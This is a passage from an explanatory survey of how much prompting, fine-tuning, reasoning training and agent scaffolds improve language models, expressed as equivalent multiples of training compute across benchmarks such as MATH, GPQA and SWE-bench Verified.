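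Few-shot prompting shows a similar pattern. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 given solved examples beat the 175-billion-parameter version given none. On PhysicalQA and CoQA, the small model beat only a model about twice its size, and on PhysicalQA that larger model had also been given one example. Lifland and colleagues found two more tasks with gains above 200 and six with gains between 1 and 2. The average gain across such a set depends almost entirely on how many of the extreme tasks it includes.

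### Fine-tuning

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, built Minerva by training PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and mathematical web pages with the formulas intact. This took about a tenth as much compute as PaLM's pre-training, more than any other fine-tuning in the survey.

Fine-tuning can have a gain of 1,700 on one mathematics test and 5 on another because plain PaLM's score rises much more slowly with training compute on the first. For the smallest model, fine-tuning raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 1.5% to 14.1%, and on GSM8K, a set of middle-school word problems, from 4.1% to 16.2%. Both improvements are about 12 points. The largest version of plain PaLM used 67 times as much training compute as the smallest, and scored only 7 points higher on MATH but 52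 points higher on GSM8K. On a straight line through those two versions, a 12-point improvement is equivalent to a gain of about 1,400 on MATH and 2.6 on GSM8K. Davidson and colleagues fitted their lines to all three sizes of PaLM and got 1,700 and 5.

Direct comparisons between models don't rely on the fitted line. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM on MATH, so the gain there is equivalent to more than 67 times the training compute. On GSM8K the middle-sized Minerva fell slightly short of the largest PaLM, which had 9 times its training compute, so the gain is below 9 times. By this method, the gain on MATH is at least 7 times the gain on GSM8K, compared with 340 times using the fitted line.

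Majority voting, in which the model submits its most common answer from up to 256 attempts, widened the contrast again. It raised the fitted gain from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 1,700 to 1,200,000 on MATH. The survey's summary table gives only "> 2000" for the two tests with the largest gains, instead of these implausible fitted figures.

The labels in that summary table could also mislead anyone comparing capabilities. The table gives Minerva's fine-tuning a gain of more than 67 on "math benchmarks" and about 5 on "STEM benchmarks". But the second group includes GSM8K, which contains only mathematics, and the first includes OCWCourses, which has undergraduate problems from courses such as solid-state chemistry and special relativity. The groups separate hard tests, on which plain PaLM had barely started to improve, from easier ones, so the two gains are weak evidence about whether the technique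 helps more with mathematics than with science.

InstructGPT has the largest gain outside mathematics. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then used reinforcement learning to reward the kind of output that people preferred. Fine-tuning on demonstrations improved human ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and reinforcement learning added more than a further 130-fold increase would have. Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two factors to get a 3,900-fold gain, although the largest plain GPT-3 model in the comparison was only about 130 times the size of the smallest. They call the figure overly optimistic because the reinforcement learning had optimised the model for exactly this kind of rating.

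Results on standard language benchmarks were more mixed. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on TruthfulQA and two summarising tests, a gain of more than 130-fold. Fine-tuning made little or no difference on many other benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues note that common-sense reasoning improved little.

### Two estimates for chain-of-thought prompting

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting twice, and the two sets of results hardly overlap. The first set comes from Google's experiments with PaLM. The gain was highest on letter concatenation, a toy task in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a name. Step-by-step prompting helped more on this task than moving from the smallest PaLM to the largest, so the gain is equivalent to over 67 times the training compute. When the names were longer than those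 in the prompt's examples, the lower bound fell to 9. The gain was also about 9 on two sets of arithmetic word problems and on a test of common-sense knowledge about sport, and smaller on the remaining mathematics and common-sense tests. The values 9 and 67 recur because PaLM came in only three sizes, so a direct comparison could produce few other values.

The second set uses Anthropic models, tested on eight question sets. Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain of 2 on HellaSwag, 1.7 on OpenBookQA, 1.5 on the harder half of ARC (a school science test), 1.4 on the easier half of ARC and on TruthfulQA, 1.3 on LogiQA, and 1.2 on MMLU (a broad exam of academic knowledge). The eighth test, Aqua, has no meaningful figure because its slope is negative, but the prompt helped the larger model so much there that the true gain may well be the highest of the eight.

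Davidson and colleagues attribute the drop to PaLM's undertraining and to the less mathematical tasks in the second set. If the tasks explain the drop, chain-of-thought prompting helps some capabilities more than others, but if undertraining explains it, the high figures were largely a measurement error and the technique never helped that much with anything.

Good independent evidence supports the second reason. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step and direct answers from 110 papers. Step-by-step answers improved scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. The paper's own experiments, with 14 models and 20 data sets, showed the same pattern. They found little or no benefit on either half of ARC, and as much as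 95% of the benefit on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the answer. These results fit the gains of 1.2 to 1.5 on MMLU and the two halves of ARC.

These results are in percentage points, so neither a scaling curve nor an undertrained model can distort them. For the same reason, they can't show how much of the gain of 67 was real. The second explanation also doesn't fit the sport result well, because that test involves no mathematics. Still, both explanations are probably partly right. Lifland and colleagues thought it was debatable which set of estimates was more relevant, and settled on a gain of about 3.

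To find out why the benefit is so concentrated, Sprague and colleagues split problems into planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, and execution, such as solving the equations. Chain-of-thought prompting mainly helped with execution. Models did better still when they wrote the plan and passed it to an external solver. The prompt therefore helps in roughly the same way as Toolformer's calculator, by letting the model carry out long calculations reliably, and it helps little on tasks that don't need them.

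### Differences between tasks and between techniques

The gain from one technique can vary more between tasks than gains vary between techniques on a single task, which makes it hard for forecasters to give each technique a single number. The survey has estimates for four approaches on GSM8K. Minerva's fine-tuning had a gain of 5, fine-tuning with majority voting 6, chain-of-thought prompting about 9, and using a fine-tuned model to pick the best of 100 candidate solutions more than 26. The largest gain is about five times the smallest. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting alone varied more than that between arithmetic word problems and MMLU, and more than fiftyfold between letter concatenation and MMLU.

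Gains from different techniques can also vary greatly on the same test. On MATH, they range from about 8 for process supervision to 1,700 for Minerva's fine-tuning, though the baseline for process supervision already included another enhancement. Still, the task a developer wants the model to do is often a better guide to the gain than the technique used.

Lifland and colleagues still tried to give each technique a single number. They sorted the tests into types, such as mathematics, coding and question answering, and discounted the gains of techniques that helped with only some types. This reduced InstructGPT's gain from over 3,900 to about 30, and Toolformer's from over 20 to about 7. They describe these adjustments as ad hoc and admit that an "average task" is not well defined. They recommend analysing benchmarks from a specific domain to estimate gains in that domain.

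The survey's estimates cover factual knowledge, language, common sense, mathematics, science and programming, but not the capabilities that worry safety researchers most, such as persuasion, deception, hacking and biological weapons. Davidson and colleagues deliberately left out tests of fairness, alignment and safety because they considered them less related to capabilities. They do describe agents that planned chemical syntheses and drafted a phishing email, but a bare language model can't attempt most of what such agents do, so there is no baseline to compare them with. InstructGPT's ratings come closest to a social measurement, but they show only whether people preferred an answer, not whether it changed their minds. Lifland and colleagues concluded that researchers should run experiments on dangerous capabilities directly, because gains on other tasks are a poor substitute.

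## Reasoning training and longer thinking

A prompt such as "think step by step" leaves a model's parameters unchanged and relies on whatever written reasoning the model learned in pre-training. Reasoning training instead updates the parameters by training the model on problems until it can make good use of a long chain of thought, which it then writes without being prompted.

### How reasoning training works

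DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has publicly described how it trained an experimental model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, explains that the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no human-written examples of reasoning. The model attempted problems, and simple rules scored each attempt on whether the answer was right (or the code ran correctly) and whether the output followed the required format. The algorithm then made the model more likely to produce text like that in high-scoring attempts.

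R1-Zero reasoned well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer process for the released model. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning using only reasoning tasks that a computer could mark, and this stage mainly taught the model to reason. Next, it collected the model's best answers, mixed them with other data such as ordinary writing, and fine-tuned on the mixture. A second round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of requests and used reward models trained on preferences.

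Sprague and colleagues published their paper in the same month that o1 appeared, so it is a good record of what prompting could do without reasoning training. They called a problem symbolic if it has a natural and widely accepted translation into a formal system, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. Multiplying 12 by 4 is symbolic, but working out where on a river you could hold a cup upright and catch water isn't. In their experiments, step-by-step prompts beat direct answers by up to 67 points on GSM8K and 42 on MATH, but helped little with non-symbolic problems.

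They also thought the comparison favored chain of thought, because a step-by-step answer uses more compute than a direct one. A fair test would let the direct method use as much compute, for example by combining answers to several prompts. To get gains on a wider range of tasks, they suggested methods beyond prompting, including models fine-tuned more heavily for chain of thought. Reasoning training is such a method, so its results show whether the gains extend to more tasks.

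### Epoch AI's estimate

In August 2025, Epoch AI published an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. They applied the sigmoid method to pairs made up of a model and its reasoning-trained version. For OpenAI's models, they fitted the curve to the GPT series.

On GPQA Diamond, o1-high (o1 at its highest thinking setting) had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Ho and Berg also found gains of around 10 when they repeated the calculation on MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American mathematics competition, and with o1-preview, o1-medium and o3-high where scores were available. For Anthropic's Claude models, the gains were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Epoch AI thinks these reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts, and that the gain is plausibly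 larger than that of the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks.

The pairs are partly guesswork. OpenAI has not confirmed which model it trained o1 from, and Ho and Berg say that o3 could well have come from the newer GPT-4.1. If so, part of the gain they measured for o3 comes from improvements in the base model. The Claude estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. The main evidence is that Anthropic described the newer model, with extended thinking switched off, as an upgraded version of the older one. DeepSeek's models would have posed a different problem, because DeepSeek partly trained V3, the apparent plain model, to imitate an earlier reasoning model, so V3 had already benefited from the enhancement.

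The gain also differed between tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, it was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. This is weak evidence that the gain differs between mathematics and science, because even the ranking of two competition-style mathematics tests depended on the model family. The GPT models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, while the Claude models gained more on MATH Level 5.

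Ho and Berg had too little data to fit curves for most other benchmarks, so they compared the average scores of reasoning and plain models. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, which implies a gain of about 1. Most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. The benchmarks that barely improved included GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and Lech Mazur's creative-writing test, in which a model has to write coherent and engaging fiction.

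Fiction is hard to mark automatically, and GeoBench depends on how well a model handles images. Ho and Berg think both factors matter, but they list exceptions. Reasoning models do notably better on VPCT, which also uses images. On AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers, o1 and o3-mini outscored GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model with a reputation for good writing and probably more training compute. It is therefore hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a particular test. The 10% estimate is probably too low for real work, because benchmarks tend to use closed questions with easily checked answers.

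### How much of the gain is thinking time

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, so Ho and Berg used it to estimate how much of the gain comes from training and how much from longer thinking. They took the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as the gain from training. They then divided the gain with extended thinking by this figure to get the gain from longer thinking. The two were roughly equal, and because they multiply, a total gain of 10 would consist of about 3.2 from each.

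In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord argues that this gives training too much credit. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the supposed training gain came from longer answers. Ord used Epoch AI's data to plot the newer model's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, and the points lay close to a straight line. He then measured how far the older model's score fell below that line at its own token count, and attributed this gap to training.

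| Benchmark | Points from training | Points from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking | Training's part of a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% | 1.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% | 2.4 |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% | 1.2 |

The last column converts Ord's figures, assuming a total gain of 10 on every test and a straight scaling curve. Under these assumptions, training's share of the points is also its share of the logarithm of the gain. On GPQA Diamond, for example, training contributes 9 of the 24 points, so its gain is 10^(9/24), or about 2.4.

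By these estimates, training alone helped most on the science test, GPQA Diamond. Even if the total gain were, for example, a factor of 40 on Mock AIME and 10 on GPQA Diamond, training would account for factors of only about 1.3 and 2.4 respectively, and the larger gain in mathematics would come entirely from longer thinking. Ord concedes that a straight line can't be right for Mock AIME, where scores approach the limits of the scale, but reports that training still contributes much less than longer thinking with any sigmoid he fits. His result depends on the same guess about which Claude models form a pair.

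A compute-equivalent gain for a reasoning model therefore means little unless the amount of thinking is also reported. Epoch AI found that larger thinking budgets tended to produce larger gains, so the same model could have a gain of 5 or 20 depending on a setting the user controls. Most of the extra compute is used during inference. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than their base models but needed roughly 30 times as much inference compute for their headline results, and this extra compute is needed for every answer.

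Ord cites estimates that multiplying inference compute by 1,000 improves a model about as much as multiplying training compute by 100. By those estimates, 30 times as much thinking is equivalent to 30^(2/3), or about 10, times as much training compute, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. But the same data can also give a much larger figure. The total improvements in the table are 34 points on MATH Level 5 and 24 on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's straight-line trends for models from many developers rise by 17 and 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, so both improvements are equivalent to about 100 times as much training compute, and the gain is no larger on the mathematics test than on the science test.

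Extra reinforcement learning also becomes less valuable as an enhancement as its share of training compute grows. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart of scores on AIME, the competition behind the mock test. Ord reads it as showing that 100 times as much thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. He estimates that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves performance as much as about three times as much thinking, which by the conversion above is equivalent to only about 2.2 times as much training compute. While reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training, this gain required little extra compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, a further tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord interprets a chart from xAI as suggesting that its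 Grok 4 model had reached this point in July 2025.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the benefits of reinforcement learning come largely from longer chains of thought, but doubts the numbers, because OpenAI removed the values from the compute axis of its chart and better algorithms can make reinforcement learning much more efficient. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's price per token was higher, so the total cost fell threefold over those eight months.

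Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) adds that models use more compute partly because they now take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. It illustrates the distinction with invented data. The distinction matters more for long agent tasks than for Epoch AI's estimate, which compares models on the same questions. Falling prices are more relevant to that estimate because, although they don't change the gain, an ability that requires an expensive thinking budget this year may be affordable to many more people next year.

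In October 2025, Ord expected that reinforcement learning could be scaled up cheaply by only about another factor of ten. Progress has not visibly slowed since. On Epoch AI's general capabilities index, the best reasoning models have improved by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The index doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better pre-training, so it can't show which of them caused the gains.

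### Outside mathematics, science and code

Nobody appears to have published a newer compute-equivalent estimate of reasoning gains by domain, and the August 2025 figures cover only mathematics and science. More recent work uses other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times faster on three of four measures of progress, all of which rely heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, an index based on WeirdML V2, did not show this pattern. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Programming ability may therefore have improved unevenly too.

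*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, allows a direct comparison between kinds of task. It tested 11 models at several thinking levels on problems written by experts, and scored them on an ability scale where the whole leaderboard spans about 3 units. Moving from low to medium and then to high thinking added about 0.59 units in quantitative reasoning, 0.57 in logical reasoning and 0.38 on problems that mainly require following constraints. The largest gain is only about one and a half times the smallest, but the benchmark was likely to produce small differences because each problem deliberately mixes several kinds of reasoning and avoids specialist knowledge. Converting these units into training compute would require scores from plain models of several sizes, which the study does not provide.

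Smaller studies suggest that thinking does much less on some other tasks. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models with thinking on and off on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Thinking raised Claude Opus 4's score by 3.9 points in logical reasoning and by 0.2 in reading comprehension. The models already scored close to the maximum, so a gain of a few points could remove about half of the remaining errors. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), three models predicted how individual people would answer survey questions. Thinking changed accuracy by no more than 2 points and took 3 to 21 times as long. However, it improved the correlation between the predictions and people's real answers when the models had the most information about those people.

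Thinking can also lower scores. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) compared a model with and without thinking on teaching tasks. With thinking, it was 3.4 points better at judging how well questions distinguish between students, but 7.7 points worse at predicting which wrong answer students choose most often. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that thinking had a negligible effect on medical questions in Alibaba's Qwen models. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) had models try to persuade one another, and thinking changed the persuaders' success by between −8.7 and +1.7 points. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark with 72 domains, such as simple factual recall, in which thinking brings little or no benefit.

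Most of these studies switch thinking on and off in a model that has already had reasoning training, so they measure the gain from longer thinking but not any gain the training gave both modes. On a test where scores rise slowly with training compute, even a small effect can be a large compute-equivalent gain.

Social reasoning is the only area in which published scores allow a rough conversion to training compute. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on three benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe, want or feel. On ToMBench, which covers a broad range of mental states, Qwen3-8B scored 67.4% without thinking and 72.9% with it, while Qwen3-32B scored 75.4% without thinking. Qwen3-32B has four times as many parameters, so it took four times as much training compute if Alibaba trained both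 models on the same amount of text. Thinking raised the smaller model's score by 5.5 points, compared with 8 points from the larger size, which makes it equivalent to multiplying training compute by 4^(5.5/8), or about 2.6. The same calculation gives about 1.4 for the larger model. Two model sizes are too few for a reliable slope, but both figures are below the 3.2 or so that Epoch AI's even split implies for longer thinking on mathematics and science.

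On ToMATO, which uses conversations between characters, both Qwen models scored lower with thinking, so the gain was below 1. The third benchmark, HiToM, asks what one character thinks another character thinks, up to four layers deep. OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged thinking hurts performance on hard social problems. Their set-up may have exaggerated the effect, because they limited output to 2,048 tokens where they could. The wrong answers of DeepSeek-R1, another of the models, clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, so some may have been wrong because they were cut off.

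## Agent scaffolds and tools in coding and computer work

To repair a program or order something from a website, a model has to act and see the results. A language model outputs only text, so it needs a scaffold to turn some of that text into actions. Longer thinking can't replace the scaffold, because it changes only the text the model writes before its answer.

### One turn of the loop

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the scaffold sends the model a prompt with the bug report, a list of tools, and instructions for using them. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a command that searches the code for a function's name. The scaffold extracts the command from the reply, runs it on an isolated computer, and adds the output to the conversation. The model reads the output and proposes its next action. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches its limit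 on messages or tokens.

ReAct does little more than this, while other scaffolds use extra calls to the model on each turn. In Triframe, which METR uses in its own tests, one call suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Only the highest-rated action runs. Commercial coding agents are closer to ReAct, according to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). OpenAI's Codex runs a simple loop with a better file editor, and Anthropic's Claude Code can also start helper agents that search the code or plan the next steps.

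Small details of a scaffold can matter. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agents often saved their changes to the project's history too early, which left their final submission empty. One extra check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2% by stopping the agents from losing finished work, without improving their programming skill.

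### Why the gain is often undefined

Most agent tasks have no compute-equivalent gain, because a model without tools can't run code, however much compute is used to train it. Toolformer's calendar tool raised the same problem for questions about today's date, but with agents the problem affects whole benchmarks.

WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites, is a partial exception. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of scaffold design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), lists scores for what it calls the model alone. This baseline presumably includes a minimal scaffold, because a model can't click on anything unless a program carries out its clicks. GPT-3.5 completed 8.9% of the tasks on this baseline and 29.1% with a scaffold called WebPilot. GPT-4 completed 14.9% on the baseline. If GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute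 as GPT-3.5, the gain from WebPilot is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

Only the lower bound is reliable here. The slope formula gives a much larger figure, 10^(20.2/6.0) or about 2,300, but only because the baseline scores rise so little between the two models. Without a scaffold, the later GPT-4o scored 13.1%, slightly worse than GPT-4.

Researchers mostly use substitutes for measuring compute-equivalent gain directly. They can run one model in several scaffolds and compare the scores, or compare a change of scaffold with a change of model. If a better scaffold adds d points and a newer model in the same scaffold adds D points, the scaffold is worth d/D of a model upgrade. If the newer model took R times as much training compute, the compute-equivalent gain is R^(d/D), relative to the weaker scaffold rather than a bare model. Researchers usually stop at d/D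 because developers rarely publish training compute.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR made such a comparison to estimate how much safety margin evaluators should leave for enhancements that appear after a test. It ran agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, with up to 500,000 tokens per task. The tasks included setting up a simple web server, repairing faulty servers and cloning a small game. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the score, so the result covers more than coding.

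METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, which had only a command line and Python as tools. The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after more post-training, succeeded on 30%, a gain of 26 percentage points before rounding. Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate scaffold improved the score by a similar amount.

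METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold. It adopted OpenAI's built-in format for calling tools and added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a reward model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose one. Together, these changes raised the score only from 30% to 38%. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

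If GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5 Turbo, then by these figures OpenAI's post-training was equivalent to multiplying training compute by roughly 10. METR's own work was equivalent to multiplying it by 10^(8/26), or about 2, though the margin of error is wide enough to include no gain. Both estimates may be too low, because METR developed its techniques mainly for GPT-4 and carried them over to GPT-3.5 Turbo. More work on the weaker model might have brought the two models closer together and reduced D.

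The 26 points are also open to doubt. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It also chose tasks it expected to be of medium difficulty for its agents, which tends to exaggerate differences between them. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, so a developer with full access might have gained more than 8 points. The tasks also involved few dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI's post-training may have improved less, leaving more room for enhancements.

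Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. METR left out LATS because it needs feedback on several submissions, which these tasks don't allow. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that post-training by a model's developer can improve performance far more than a scaffold someone else builds around the finished model. Later results also need to be read with this distinction in mind.

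### Scaffolds and model upgrades on SWE-bench Verified

Scaffolds seemed to matter more on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems from SWE-bench. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. The model solved about 33% of the problems, compared with 62.2% in the best public scaffold for the same model. The best scaffolds typically used more inference compute and built in knowledge of the benchmark, for example through separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again.

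Pimpale and colleagues forecast that this gap would persist. They expected agents to reach 54% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 with light elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they forecast a smaller gap, with scores of 55% and 66%, probably because fewer people had worked on scaffolds for it. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was too low for simple scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5, available by then, solved 76.8% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python, and 80.9% in Anthropic's best reported set-up. The gap was 4 points instead of the forecast 33. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored the recent growth in inference compute, and the 76.8% included extended thinking.

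Guo and colleagues collected results that allow scaffold changes to be compared with model upgrades. In one scaffold, SWE-agent with tools, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 raised the score by 24.2 points, from 49.0% to 73.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds, a spread of 20 points, or 83% of the gain from the upgrade. Guo and colleagues group Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 together, and this group's scores in public scaffolds ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, a spread equal to 18% of that gain. The table separates the two Opus models and includes an extra score for Opus 4 that Guo and colleagues give in a note.

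| Model | Lowest score in a public scaffold | Highest score in a public scaffold | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) | 20.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.2% (SWE-agent with tools) | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.4% (SWE-agent with tools) | 7.5 |
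| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 73.2% (SWE-agent with tools) | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 77.6% (OpenHands) | 0.8 |

The spread shrinks with almost every new model, but part of the pattern comes from mixing model versions. The range of 73.2% to 77.6% comes from Opus 4 in one scaffold and Opus 4.5 in another. The 33.6% score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is labeled with the date of the June 2024 version, while at least some of its other scores come from the improved October 2024 version. Without the 33.6% score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranges only from 49.0% to 53.6%, a spread of 4.6 points. Pimpale and colleagues don't specify which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet they compared, so mixing versions may have widened their gap too.

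A cleaner test is to compare the same two scaffolds across models. SWE-agent with tools beat mini-SWE-agent by 10.4 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4. Saturation could explain this decline, because fewer unsolved problems remain as scores rise. The advantage still falls from 0.43 to 0.35 to 0.27 on the log-odds scale, which allows for a ceiling of 100%. But if 15% of the problems were unsolvable in practice, the ceiling would be 85% and the advantage would be 0.57, 0.58 and 0.47, a smaller decline. The data therefore can't rule out saturation as the main cause.

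The other plausible cause is that developers have trained models to do what scaffolds used to do. Guo and colleagues describe a shift towards training models in interactive environments, where they learn to plan, use tools and check their work themselves. This would explain why mini-SWE-agent, which leaves most decisions to the model, solves only four fewer problems out of 500 than a much richer scaffold when both use Opus 4.5. If so, the enhancement is still valuable but is now part of the baseline, as with the post-training in METR's experiment, so comparing scaffolds on the finished model no longer detects it.

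Skills learned by fine-tuning on records of agents solving SWE-bench-style problems may be narrow. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested open models that other developers had fine-tuned this way. They built three new tasks from Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, in which models generated, completed and repaired code without a scaffold. The fine-tuned models did little or no better than their base models on these tasks or on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. Any gains from the fine-tuning on SWE-bench therefore probably came largely from learning the benchmark's workflow. However, the models were small, and the broader training of frontier models may transfer better.

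The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found signs of a similar narrowing on SWE-bench. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best external scaffolds had their largest advantage over a basic ReAct agent in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. AISI could not tell whether the apparent narrowing in later tests occurred because scaffolds were becoming less useful, the benchmark was saturating, or scaffold developers needed time to catch up with new models.

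### Benchmarks with more room to improve

Scaffolds still make a large difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work through a command line, so new models have not made them unimportant in general. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with scores in at least three scaffolds, and the median spread within a model was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% to 76.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% to 80.2%. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 13.7 points higher in its best scaffold than in a plainer one called Terminus 2. Upgrading from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex within Terminus 2 added 10.7 points, less than the gain from the better scaffold.

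These leaderboard submissions may differ in prompts and budgets as well as scaffolds. The better scaffolds can also use much more inference compute. With Opus 4.6, the top scaffold used a median of 755,000 input tokens per attempt, compared with 79,000 for Terminus 2.

METR found much smaller differences when it tested commercial scaffolds in February 2026. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct using Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about even with chance, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

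The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. On Terminal-Bench, too, Opus 4.6 scored lower with Claude Code (58.0%) than with Terminus 2 (62.9%). METR points out that people mostly use the commercial products interactively and check in on the agent's work. GPT-5 in Codex, for instance, sometimes ended its run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR's scaffolds are also general, while teams that submit to a leaderboard can adapt theirs to the benchmark's tasks. A large spread between scaffolds on a leaderboard may therefore partly reflect how well each one fits the benchmark.

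### A controlled comparison on GAIA

Most of these comparisons combine results from different teams, but Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran the whole comparison himself and registered his hypotheses in advance. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts per question and extended thinking switched off for every model.

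The three scaffolds were ReAct, one in which a planner, an actor and a rater take turns, and one in which the model writes a full plan before carrying it out. The table gives the results on the harder questions, excluding runs that ended in a particular software error, which affected only Anthropic's models.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
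| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

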